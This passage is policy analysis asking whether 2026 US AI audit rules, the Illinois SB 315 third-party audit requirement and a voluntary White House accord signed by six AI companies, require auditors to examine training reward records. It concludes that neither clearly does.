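None of the audit provisions adopted in the United States in 2026 clearly covers training rewards. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which could include reward logs if the developer's safety framework relies on them. But the sections on the framework and the audit don't mention rewards, and the definitions mention reinforcement learning only to count the computing power that went into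 a model. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September is voluntary. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and to have an outside auditor assess whether their controls work. That text doesn't mention rewards either, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no single testing method. An auditor could reasonably ask for reward records under both, since it is hard to monitor alignment during training without knowing what the training rewards, but a developer that had never kept a record of its reward verdicts could probably pass either audit.
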